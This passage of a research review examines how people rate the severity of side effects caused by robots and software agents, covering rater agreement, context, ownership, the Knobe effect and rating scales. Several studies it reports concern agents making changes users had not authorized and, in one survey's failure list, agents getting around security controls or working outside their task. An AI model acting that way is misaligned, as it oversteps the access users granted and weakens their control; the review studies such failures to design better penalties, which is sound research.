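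To check the default policy, three volunteers who were not authors rated 106 changes as authorized, not authorized or unsure, without seeing the program's verdicts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.63. On 78 changes, a clear majority chose either authorized or not authorized, and the program's verdict matched theirs on 72. In the other six, the program had flagged a change that most of the volunteers thought was authorized. The remaining 28 changes had no clear majority. Across all 318 ratings, 75 were "unsure".

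The 92% match therefore leaves out about a quarter of the changes, the ones people found hardest to settle. The volunteers also disagreed with the benchmark about when an agent should ask a question first. A majority thought the agent should ask in 10 of 13 tasks the benchmark treats as ambiguous, but also in 8 of 48 it treats as clear.

Even a rule that everyone accepted would not settle how large the penalty for each violation should be. The program records who could see a change, but a comment on an internal ticket and an email to the wrong customer each count as one violation.

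### Does a written boundary raise agreement?

Raters might be expected to agree more when they apply a boundary that someone has already written down than when they weigh harms themselves. At first sight, the figures for software agents fit this idea:

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Cases | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Two annotators, shown a program's verdict | Whether the agent went beyond its job | 50 runs | 0.73 (Cohen's kappa) |
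| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Three volunteers | Whether the user had authorized a change | 106 changes | 0.63 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Pochampally | Three students | Whether the agent should act or hold back | 156 scenarios | .543 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Jones and colleagues | Three researchers | Whether a flagged run was a real case of unintended harm | 166 runs | 0.453 (Fleiss' kappa) |

The highest of these figures comes from the study with a declared boundary, and the lowest from the one in which raters had to judge harm. The next section covers a study of how agents should recover from harm, which had an even lower kappa of 0.15.

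But much of the gap between the top and bottom rows may come from how the researchers chose the cases. Jones and colleagues gave their raters only runs that the evaluator had flagged. Half of the runs Qu and colleagues used were ones the program had passed, and both annotators passed all of them. These 25 easy agreements raise the kappa. Among the 25 runs the program had flagged, the counts imply that both annotators flagged 14, only one flagged 6, and neither flagged 5. On those runs alone, kappa is about 0.46, almost the same as in the harm study. With so few runs, this figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.8), but it removes the main reason for thinking the written boundary helped.

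Kappa can change with the cases being rated, even when the raters and the question stay the same. The three researchers in the harm study had a kappa of 0.525 on runs by Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.400 on runs by Claude 4.5 Opus. That gap is larger than the one between the second and third rows of the table.

The studies also differ in who did the rating. Each used at most three raters per case, so one unusually strict rater could lower the coefficient a lot. Researchers who have spent months discussing what counts as harm may agree more than strangers would, and computer science students may share assumptions about calendars and files that other users do not. The raters who judged harm had detailed written guidelines, and those in the study with a declared boundary also had written instructions.

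Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the same people answer both questions. In the harm study, raters were unanimous more often on whether something had happened than on whether it was harmful. In Pochampally's study, two reviewers from his lab examined 200 actions that models had taken and judged whether each one carried out the intended action. They agreed on 97.0% of the actions, with a kappa of .687. On the optional question of whether the task had been completed correctly, their kappa was only .173.

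Both comparisons suggest that people agree more readily when they check an action against a description than when they judge its merits. This doesn't quite match the original idea, because neither study varied whether raters had a written boundary. A direct test would have two randomly chosen groups of raters judge the same actions, with only one group given a written boundary.

Higher agreement in such a test would still not show that people accept the boundary. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the program flagged 58 changes, and the volunteers, who did not have to follow its rule, thought the user had authorized 6 of them. An agent trained on the program's flags would avoid those 6 anyway.

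### How serious users think agents' failures are

Most of these studies asked for a yes or a no, but a penalty also depends on how bad a side effect is. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, such as working on things outside the task or getting around a security control. They then asked 73 people who regularly hand tasks to AI agents to rate how serious different failures were. Two of the researchers also labelled the same 95 posts to check an automatic classifier. They usually agreed on what kind of failure a user was describing, with an average kappa of 0.71.

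Each participant read scenarios about five kinds of failure and rated each from 1 ("not at all serious") to 5 ("extremely serious"). Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind. The average rating was 4.24 for getting around a security control and 4.14 for exposing private information. At the low end, the averages were 1.83 for misstating which tools the agent has and 1.93 for asking for permission unnecessarily. Not all of these are side effects, since an agent that asks too many questions has changed nothing, but the differences between kinds are far larger than chance would explain. People who use agents a lot seem to share a sense of what is very serious and what is trivial.

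These averages do not show how much two people would disagree about the same failure. Mittal and colleagues wrote three scenarios for each kind, so two people who rated the same kind may have read different scenarios. The participants were also much alike, with 45% working in software engineering, 32% in research, and two-thirds aged between 25 and 34.

People can also give a failure a low rating even when it caused a lot of work. One participant described an agent that had gone beyond its task. The participant threw away all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure only "slightly serious". If the software recorded that answer as "mild", the agent would get little information about the work it had caused.

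Respondents differed most clearly by experience. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who had not but thought it could happen, and 0.84 points less serious than people who thought it implausible. These differences were a quarter to a third as large as the gap between the kinds rated most and least serious, which was about 2.4 points.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that experienced users worry less about a failure because they have found practical ways to deal with it. These users may also have met milder versions of the failure than other people imagined. Either way, a developer who collected severity labels only from people who had experienced a failure would probably set a lower penalty for it than one who asked people who had not.

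## Which features of a situation change people's judgement of a side effect?

Water that a cleaning robot spills on bathroom tiles soon dries, but the same amount of water on a laptop can destroy it. A person can therefore label the first spill "none" and the second "severe" without being inconsistent. Research on robots and software agents suggests that people's judgements depend on what the agent damages, whether anyone can undo the damage, who suffers from it, who is nearby and what the user asked for. Many of these studies measured trust, approval or appropriateness instead of severity, so they are better evidence of which facts matter than of how large a penalty should be.

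### The kind of damage and whether anyone can undo it

In *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (2018), Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 50 people to imagine living with a robot and to rate 20 mistakes it might make, from 1 (small) to 7 (big). The table shows eight of the mistakes.

| The robot's mistake | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
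| Puts the user's phone in the toaster instead of charging it | 6.18 | 1.20 |
| Reveals the user's private information to a visitor | 6.12 | 1.48 |
| Leaves the pet hamster outside in very cold weather | 5.62 | 1.70 |
| Burns a T-shirt while ironing it | 4.44 | 1.76 |
| Spills coffee on the carpet | 4.08 | 1.91 |
| Knocks a beautiful vase to the floor | 3.90 | 1.69 |
| Changes the channel during the user's favourite show | 2.98 | 1.69 |
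| Puts a drink on the wrong side of the table | 2.56 | 1.61 |

People differed a great deal in how they rated the same mistake. For 16 of the 20 mistakes, including the vase, at least one person gave a 1 and at least one gave a 7. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017) called the ratings consistent in *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors*, an earlier report on the survey, which is true of the averages. The published means and standard deviations imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.30 for one person's rating and about 0.95 for the average of all 50 people's ratings. The kind of mistake therefore matters to people in general, but it predicts one person's rating poorly.

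Some participants also said what makes an error small. Of the 27 who answered an open question, 60% described small errors as those that are reversible and that the robot can take care of. The ratings fit this only in part. Nobody can make a visitor forget a secret, and anyone can move a drink, but a broken vase is also gone for good and it scored below the middle of the scale. People seem to ask what they have lost as well as whether they can get it back. One participant wanted to know how much she had paid for the robot, because she would tolerate less from an expensive one. (Not all of the 20 mistakes are side effects. Bringing an orange when the user asked for coffee is simply a failure to do the task, and its mean of 4.04 was almost the same as that for coffee on the carpet.)

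Reversibility also affects what people do around a faulty robot. *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues) describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow a robot's odd instructions when they could easily undo the damage.

Raters can confuse how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Someone who labels a wobbling cup "mild" may think that it probably won't fall, or that a spill would do no harm. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), which describes a way for robots to limit the damage when they fail, uses one number for the probability that a part of the robot harms something around it during a failure and another for how severe that harm would be. Hot coffee gets a higher severity than iced water even if both are equally likely to spill.

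Customer reviews offer evidence of how robot owners judge failures. *Perceived Failure Severity of Domestic Robots* (2025) applied the language model RoBERTa to 8,306 reviews of robot vacuum cleaners and used their sentiment to study how severe customers find different failures. An earlier study, *Using online customer reviews to classify, predict, and learn*, sorted 10,072 Amazon reviews of household robots by the failures they describe and compared these with the star ratings. It found that technical failures harmed customers' experience more than problems in interacting with the robot or problems with the company's service.

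Reviews are a weak guide to side effects because a star rating covers the whole product. A vacuum cleaner that stops working after a week may get one star even if it never scratched a wall. A customer whose vacuum did scratch a wall may still give it five stars for clean floors and not mention the scratch.

### Who could get hurt, and who owns the damaged thing

Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld (2017) concluded in *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure* that risk to oneself affects people's judgement of a robot's failure more than the price of the object does. Participants watched staged clips of an industrial robot called Baxter failing to put an object into a container, so that the object fell towards the floor. Morales Garza describes the clips in *Failure Is an Option* (2018). Participants rated falling drinking glasses as more severe than a falling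 laptop, although Adubor and her colleagues had expected them to judge by the cost of the damage. The researchers' explanation was that the person in the scene was close to breaking glass.

The result is striking because a laptop costs much more than a few glasses. But a laptop may also survive a fall that would almost certainly break a glass. A cleaner test would use the same object each time and change only how close the person stands.

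Morales and colleagues tried to create a sense of real danger. A Baxter robot packed groceries in front of 64 people, one at a time, and failed in ways the researchers had planned. It damaged property by crushing a bag of crisps or pushing the whole grocery bag off the table. It also threatened the participant by throwing a foam potato past their shoulder or swinging its arm while holding a cereal box.

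The extent of the property damage affected some judgements. People who saw the robot crush the crisps gave it an average of 6.52 out of 10 for how far they could count on it to do its job, while those who saw it push the bag to the floor gave it 5.31. The people who saw it crush the crisps also found it more predictable. Answers to direct questions about overall trust did not differ significantly, and neither did answers from people who had seen different threats. Everyone saw one property failure and one threat, so the experiment cannot show which kind of behaviour people minded more.

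The experiment shows that danger is hard to study in a laboratory. The threats made 53 of the 64 participants visibly move away from the robot, but 31 said afterwards that they did not believe the failures were accidents, and many thought the failures were part of the experiment. People who assume that a university would not let a robot hurt them may judge a threat less harshly than they would at home.

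People presumably also mind a side effect more when it affects their own belongings. Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2022), in *Is it personal?*, tested this with 39 students and a robot that sorted laundry. Each student brought some clothes from home and mixed them with the laboratory's. For most students, the robot later dropped one item, either the student's or the laboratory's, on the floor or into a rubbish bin. On a trust scale from 5 to 25, trust fell by an average of 4.75 points when the robot mishandled the student's clothes and 3.6 points when it mishandled the laboratory's. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Only about half of the students found the situation believable.

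In a second experiment, Gideoni and colleagues gave 40 students money and charged them for the time the robot took, which was longer when it failed. Different groups lost nothing, 50, 70 or 90 shekels. Only those who lost 70 shekels trusted the robot significantly less than those who lost nothing. If losing money lowers trust, losing 90 shekels should have lowered it at least as much, so with ten people per group the result is hard to interpret. In a third experiment, the robot got the gender of either the participant or the experimenter wrong, and it made no difference whose.

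Ownership may still matter, because these experiments measured trust in the robot. A person can be upset that a robot ruined their shirt without thinking it less reliable than if it had ruined somebody else's.

### People nearby

An action that damages nothing can still be unwelcome because of where people are. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) generated 1,000 pictures of a simulated living room with a robot in it. Software varied the number and positions of people, children and animals, which way they faced and whether music was playing. For each picture, 15 people rated actions such as vacuuming, mopping, carrying food and starting a conversation from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate").

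People's ratings of how appropriate it was for a robot to vacuum, mop or carry large objects such as tables depended on how far the robot was from the nearest group of people. They did not consider vacuuming or moving furniture appropriate very close to someone, but they rated starting a conversation as more appropriate when the robot was close to a person. This evidence is fairly strong because the placement was random, so a link between distance and ratings is unlikely to come from some other difference between the rooms.

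Penalizing a robot for being close to people would be wrong as a general rule. The penalty would suit a robot that vacuums, but it would make a robot that is supposed to talk to people keep its distance.

The study is less informative about agreement between raters. It reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for actions within a marked circle and 0.851 for actions in the direction of an arrow, and treats anything over 0.70 as good agreement. But Cronbach's alpha can be high when each rater judges similar actions consistently, even if the raters disagree with each other. For example, one rater might object to both vacuuming and mopping in a room while another objects to neither. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, could be much lower for the same ratings.

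### What the user asked for

People's judgement of a software agent's action depends a lot on what the user has authorized. In Pochampally's *DelegationBench*, support for an action fell when the user had not asked for it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied the same issue in *Assistant or Actor?*, where 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

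| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Standard deviation of the wish to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.27 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 | 1.39 |

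The researchers considered the submission check the task with the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of an assignment. Yet students wanted the agent to ask first far more often in the email task. The study classed both tasks as irreversible, but in the submission check the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting it, while the email went straight to another person. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want control, but that people probably do want it when an action both can't be undone and affects someone else.

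The researchers do not claim more than this, because the two tasks differ in several ways at once. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and they also rated the agent's success lower on the email task (3.70) than on the other tasks (at least 4.30), which may explain part of the drop in trust. But all 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review.

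Sending the email was part of the job, so it was not strictly a side effect. The agent did cause a side effect in the scheduling task when it saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. One complained that the agent had not mentioned the file, so whether an agent reports a change may affect how people judge it.

The last column of the table suggests that disagreement also depends on the situation. The students nearly all agreed about the email but were much more divided about the other tasks. This is partly because an average of 4.65 on a 5-point scale leaves little room for differences, but it would also make sense for people to agree most about the clearest cases.

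### How the importance of each attribute changes with the subject

The largest study of how context affects people's judgements of software agents, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), is about repairing harm. It gives the example of an agent that installs a software update and accidentally lets an attacker take over the computer. The agent could disconnect the machine at once, remove the malicious program, or wipe the disk and start again. Each plan has drawbacks, and people may disagree about which to choose.

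To find out what people look for in a plan, Li and colleagues used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. They then showed 20 people with programming skills two scenarios each, with a pair of plans for each scenario. The participants explained what they liked and disliked about both plans and which one they would choose. From these 40 responses, the researchers drew up eight attributes:

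- comprehensiveness: whether the plan deals with all the harm
- focus: whether it sticks to the main problem
- likelihood of success
- speed
- long-term resolution: whether it stops the harm from happening again
- side harms: whether it avoids causing new ones
- communication with the people affected
- autonomy: whether it respects the user's choices

In the main study, 230 people judged 1,130 pairs of plans. They rated each pair on all eight attributes and chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.15. If each plan won about half the time, the two people chose the same plan in about 75 of the 130 pairs, compared with 65 expected by chance. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about −0.02 to 0.32, so the true agreement could be anywhere from none to fair.

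Li and colleagues see this as evidence of real differences in values. That may be right, but the study cannot confirm it. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study cannot rule out that inattention or random choice also lowered agreement. Some pairs of plans may have been about equally good, and a forced choice between them would split people who had no real disagreement. All the participants were native English speakers in the United States with a degree and programming skills, and a more varied group might have agreed even less.

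Across all the scenarios, people preferred faster, less comprehensive plans. One extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by 29%, with the other attributes held constant, and one extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by 27%. Li and colleagues suggest that comprehensive plans may have seemed complicated or slow.

Avoiding side harms had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that people did not care about them. The coefficient was 0.089 with a standard error of 0.096, which is compatible with an effect as large as that of speed. The question was also confusing, because raters had to say whether a plan caused any side harms using a scale defined as the degree to which the plan avoided them. One rater could have given a harmful plan a 5 and another a 1 to mean the same thing, and such mixed answers would pull the coefficient towards zero.

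To see whether context changes what people value, Li and colleagues had software sort the scenarios' vocabulary into ten topics, such as mental health support and traffic routing. They then fitted this model for each attribute separately:

log-odds of choosing plan A = β₀ + β × d + Σ bₖtₖ + Σ γₖ × tₖ × d

Here d is plan A's rating on the attribute minus plan B's, and tₖ is the share of the scenario that belongs to topic k. The bₖ allow for any tendency to choose plan A more often in some topics. The attribute's weight in a scenario is β + Σ γₖtₖ, so a higher γₖ means the attribute counts for more when topic k comes up.

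Communication mattered more in scenarios about giving people access to computer systems (γ = 0.31, 95% interval 0.26 to 0.36) than in scenarios about social media (γ = −0.12, −0.15 to −0.10). Suppose plan A scores one point higher than plan B on communication, and the two are equally likely to be chosen in a pure social media scenario. In a pure access scenario, plan A would have about a 61% chance of being chosen, other things being equal. Respect for the user's autonomy mattered most in scenarios about mental health support (γ = 0.26, 0.22 to 0.30).

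Only the differences between topics are meaningful. The ten topic shares add up to 1, so raising every γ and lowering β by the same amount would leave the predictions unchanged. The ten values for focus are all positive, from 0.12 to 0.40, but they show only that focus counts for more in some topics than in others. The intervals also look surprisingly narrow for 1,130 choices. The margins of error in the simpler regression on all eight attributes are about ±0.14 to ±0.20, and an effect specific to one topic is normally harder to estimate, so the exact figures may be less certain than the intervals suggest.

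The influence of side harms did not change reliably with the topic. Topic is also a rough stand-in for context. A scenario about mental health may involve a vulnerable person, private information and irreversible harm, and the model cannot show which of these made autonomy more important.

Li and colleagues then trained a small language model on the judgements and used it to choose among ten recovery plans before an agent acted. People who compared recordings of the results preferred this agent to an unaided one an estimated 67% of the time. When a language model instead chose the plan using a written list of the eight attributes, people preferred the agent to the unaided one an estimated 61% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to the trained model having learned how priorities change with context, though the two versions also used different language models, which may explain part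 of it. Still, the result suggests that judgements with a kappa of only 0.15 can be useful.

Choosing a repair differs from labelling a side effect because the harm has already happened, both plans aim to help, and the rater compares the plans instead of saying how bad a change is. We therefore can't use the low kappa to estimate how much people would agree on severity labels. The changing weights are more likely to apply to side effects, because urgency or a vulnerable user could also change how much people mind them.

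### When the agent's description leaves out the deciding fact

Because a classifier ignores whatever its features omit, raters who agree about everything can appear to disagree.

Suppose all raters label a robot's action "none" when it topples a vase onto carpet, because the vase survives, and "severe" when the vase lands on a hard floor and shatters. The raters can see the floor, but the software has no feature for it and records every case as "vase in the path". If Ana watches the robot in carpeted bedrooms and Ben watches it in a tiled kitchen, Ana will look lenient in the data and Ben will look strict, even though they would give the same labels in the same room.

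Suppose the robot meets 100 vases in each of two buildings, and the raters label every case. As in the earlier example, a detour has a penalty of 3, and driving through has a penalty of 0 for a label of "none" and 10 for a label of "severe". The robot chooses the option with the lower expected penalty.

| | 60 vases over carpet, 40 over hard floor | 80 vases over carpet, 20 over hard floor |
|---|---|---|
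| Labels recorded for "vase in the path" | 60 none, 40 severe | 80 none, 20 severe |
| Chance that two random labels match | 52% | 68% |
| Expected penalty for driving through | 4 | 2 |
| What the robot does | Goes around every vase | Drives through every vase |
| Total penalty for 100 vases | 300 | 200 |
| Total penalty if the robot knew the floor | 120 | 60 |

In the first building, the robot makes 60 pointless detours, and in the second it breaks 20 vases that every rater wanted it to avoid. If the software treated all the labels as judgements of one case, Krippendorff's alpha would be 0 in both buildings, even though the raters share the same view. A classifier that picked the most common label would choose "none" in both, and a robot following it would break every vase that stood over a hard floor.

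The robot needs to know about the floor, as it does in the vase world of Anand and colleagues. More labels would not help, because the split would stay at 60 to 40 however many people the designers asked. A better way of combining the labels would not help either, because any single penalty for "vase in the path" is wrong for one of the two floors.

The fact that decides a rater's judgement can also be missing from what raters are shown. The vase question in the survey by Rossi and colleagues describes a beautiful vase on a little table in the entrance hall, but not what the floor is made of, what the vase cost or where it came from. Some of the spread in ratings from 1 to 7 may come from people imagining different vases. If so, the remedy is to add the missing facts to the question, whereas a fact that raters can see but the software doesn't use has to go into the agent's description of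 the state.

Even a long list of features can be incomplete. Tjomsland and colleagues describe each living room with 29 numbers, including the distance to the nearest child, the number of people on the sofa and whether music is playing, but not whether anyone is asleep. A robot that relied on this list would treat a person napping the same as a person reading in the same place, although most people would not want it to vacuum next to someone napping.

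Designers can look for a missing feature by showing several raters exactly the same scenes. If the raters agree on each scene, but labels differ between scenes with the same recorded description, the description probably lacks something. Designers can also check whether a single rater's labels vary. If the floor is the missing fact, Ana's labels for "vase in the path" will vary once she has worked in both kinds of room. If she and Ben have different values, each will tend to give the same label every time, but Ana's label will differ from Ben's. Real data can contain both patterns, so designers should check for missing features before they conclude that people's values differ, or that differences between groups and cultures explain the split.

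Adding every feature that might matter is impractical. Two yes-or-no features give four possible descriptions, but ten give 1,024, and many of those will have no labels. The agent must also be able to observe each feature. A robot can tell carpet from tiles with a camera, but it may have to ask whose T-shirt is in the laundry or whether a vase is an heirloom.

Designers can choose features with less effort by asking raters for their reasons, as Li and colleagues did when they drew eight attributes from 40 written responses. If several people explain a "severe" label by mentioning the hard floor, the designers can record whether the floor is hard in each existing scene and retrain the model without collecting new labels.

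## When do people contradict their own judgements?

People's judgements can change even when the facts have not, for example because someone reworded the question or because they saw a different robot first. If the robot's software recorded the type of floor, that would explain why Ana labels one toppled vase "none" and another "severe", but not why she gives the same vase on the same floor two different labels a week apart. Some apparent contradictions turn out to be reasonable, though, possibly including the most famous one about side effects.

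### The chairman who did not care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits. The program will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the side effect follows as predicted.

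Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed (or helped) the environment intentionally, and how much blame (or praise) he deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. The lieutenant knows the order will move the soldiers into (or out of) the enemy's line of fire, and doesn't care about that effect.

| | Bad side effect | Good side effect |
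|---|---|---|
| Called the chairman's side effect intentional | 82% | 23% |
| Called the lieutenant's side effect intentional | 77% | 30% |
| Average blame or praise, both experiments | 4.8 | 1.4 |

Each person in these experiments read only one story, so nobody contradicted themselves. But Knobe assigned the stories at random, with 39 people reading each version of the chairman story, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can stand in for human participants. The two groups should therefore have had similar ideas about intention. The gap of 59 percentage points implies that at least 59% of people, give or take about 18 points, would call the harm intentional but not the help.

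Psychologists call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, repeated the chairman experiment and found a larger effect than Knobe had. The effect may not hold everywhere, since Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* did not find it among 416 Iranian students.

### Is the asymmetry a mistake?

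The chairman foresees the side effect in both stories and is equally indifferent to it. If intention depends only on what a person has in mind, the two groups should have given the same answer.

*The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, separates explanations that appeal to people's concept of intentional action from those that do not. Knobe initially proposed that blame affects how people apply the concept. People blamed the agent heavily for a bad side effect but gave little praise for a good one. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Adams and Steadman accepted that people talk this way but doubted that it reveals their concept of intention, since "He did it intentionally" may be a way of saying that the chairman is to blame. Knobe answered this objection in a later paper.

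Other philosophers and psychologists think people are not making a mistake, because the stories differ in a way that matters. Holton's *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011) argues that anyone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but that a person follows a norm intentionally only if it guides what they do. A driver who knowingly speeds past a school is intentionally breaking the speed limit, but a driver stuck behind a slow lorry is not intentionally obeying it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarizes work by Uttich and Lombrozo that also appeals to norms. On their account, almost anyone would start a profitable program that helps the environment, so the decision to start one reveals little about the chairman's mind, but the decision to start a harmful one reveals a lot.

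Knobe later gave a similar explanation to Yale Scientific. People expect a chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment and keen to help it, so the same indifference makes him seem shockingly willing to harm it in one story and shockingly unwilling to help it in the other.

The explanation may also lie in the trade the chairman makes. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) suggests that people see the harm as a cost the chairman incurs to get the profit, and that they think costs are incurred intentionally. The help is not a cost, so the chairman doesn't have to decide to accept it. Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska (2022) also hold that what matters is how the side effect compares in value with the main effect and how it influences the main effect.

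Whether the asymmetry is a mistake depends largely on whether moral judgement affects people's answers directly or only through what they infer about the chairman's mind. Cova's *New experimental challenges to Hindriks* describes Hindriks's attempt to defend the second view by arguing that a bad side effect counts as intentional because the agent recognized it as a reason not to act and went ahead anyway. Cova's experiments challenge that account, and the question remains open.

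For a side-effect penalty, it is better to ask raters about the damage than about intention, because a rater can call a broken vase "severe" whether or not the robot broke it on purpose. Some researchers who study agents do ask about intention, however. Jones and colleagues, for example, asked whether an agent had planned the harm. If the side-effect effect extends to software agents, raters may be more likely to see a plan behind a bad result than behind a good one.

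### Robots in place of the chairman

The evidence on robots is mixed. *You Did That on Purpose!* compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android, which is a robot built to look more like a real person. The side-effect effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. None of the existing explanations the researchers tested accounted for the effect in the android.

The wording of a story can change whether people see more intention behind good or bad consequences. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people at first rated the human higher on intention and moral responsibility when the consequences were bad. The researchers then removed descriptions of what the agent was thinking and clarified the question about responsibility. After these changes, people saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones,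 for both robots and humans. The researchers suggest that people assume the best when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind.

The researchers changed the story and the question together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Still, the result suggests that the chairman's statement "I don't care at all" accounts for much of the effect in Knobe's experiment. Someone who watches a vacuum cleaner bump into a vase reads no such statement, but someone who checks a language model's written reasoning may well find one, and could judge the same file deletion differently because of it.

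People also judge harm by its role in a plan. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Bhattal, Keung and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people recruited online in the United States. Both groups judged actions that cause harm as a by-product to be more moral than actions that cause it directly, by a little under half a standard deviation. A rater might therefore be more lenient towards a robot that knocks over a vase while pushing a box than towards one that shoves the vase out of its way. That is reasonable if the rater is judging the robot's behaviour, but a label meant to record the owner's loss should be the same in both cases, because the owner loses the vase either way.

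### Wording, outcome and order

Describing a person's values to them can influence their judgement of a case that the description doesn't mention. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, people answered 14 questions and then received a random assessment of their moral values, which some of them believed came from an AI. They then chose between pairs of patients who needed a kidney. People who were told by the supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with a higher life expectancy. An assistant that tells its user "You seem to care a lot about the carpet" could likewise change the preference it is trying to learn.

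People might also judge a result more harshly when it is described as a loss. For example, a rater might give a harsher label to "the robot broke two of the ten glasses" than to "the robot delivered eight of the ten glasses safely", even though both report the same event. The robot experiments above do not test this, because they varied what the agent was thinking or whether the effect was good or bad.

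Knowing the outcome of an action can also affect how people judge it, though not always in the expected direction. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed artificial agents less when the outcome was bad than when it was neutral. They suggest that people are wary of blaming a machine once harm has occurred because this could let the responsible human escape blame. Blame and severity are separate judgements, so a rater could blame a robot less for breaking a vase and still call the damage severe.

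Raters who label by outcome are not necessarily making an error, but their average label depends on which cases they see. Suppose a robot that squeezes past a vase topples it 10% of the time, and going around has a penalty of 3, as before. Raters who judge by the result label 10 of 100 ordinary passes "severe" and 90 "none". If "severe" has a penalty of 10, the average penalty for squeezing past is 1, which is less than 3, so the robot squeezes past. If the designers want more examples of damage and choose clips so that the vase falls in half of them, the average rises to 5 and the robot takes the detour. Raters who judged the risk of the manoeuvre would give every clip the same label. Designers can find out which kind of rater they have by stopping some clips before the outcome is visible.

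A rater's own success may matter too. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous places with a simulated robot. The robot entered each place first and advised the participant whether to put on protective gear. The researchers fixed the sequence of good and bad advice in advance, so participants with the same version of the robot got different results only because they differed in when they followed its advice.

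Participants who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, for example by agreeing more strongly that it looked out for what was important to them. In the first experiment (199 people, 24 choices), each additional correct choice was associated with a rating 0.126 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second (159 people, 45 choices), the difference was 0.100 points, or about one point for every ten additional correct choices.

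Gurney and colleagues think that people's feelings about their own result affect their view of the robot. But the evidence is a correlation in data collected for another purpose, and people who understood the robot better may have both made better choices and liked it more. The results were also less consistent for the robot's ability and integrity than for its benevolence. If the same is true of side effects, a user whose work went well may forgive a scratch on the wall that a frustrated user would report.

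The evidence that viewing order affects people's ratings is much weaker. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, ran a pilot study with 14 people to see whether a cute robot gets kinder feedback. Each person judged recorded clips of the same robot with two different faces on its screen, one designed to be cute. The version people saw first got an average overall rating of 3.86 out of 5, and the second got 3.35. With so few people, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance, and Eggers and colleagues report it as a complication rather than a finding.

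The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. The cuteness ratings fit that idea, since the cute face scored 4.29 when it came second and 3.71 when it came first, while the plain face scored 2.43 when second and 3.14 when first. But each average comes from only about seven people. Feedback on the clips also favoured the cute face, with 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain face, but this difference was not statistically significant. Designers can show each rater the cases in a different random order, which spreads any order effect evenly over the cases, although each person's labels may still contain it.

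### Does the rating scale change the answer?

A rater who gives a scuffed wall 1 out of 5 on one form might give it 4 out of 10 on another. If software converts both ratings to a penalty between 0 and 10, the first becomes 2 and the second becomes 4. If the detour that avoids the wall has a penalty of 3, an agent that minimizes penalties would scuff the wall under the first rating and take the detour under the second.

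For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 texts on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The texts came from six collections, on subjects including toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries. The students could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in how precise a score could be. Each student used the scales in a random order.

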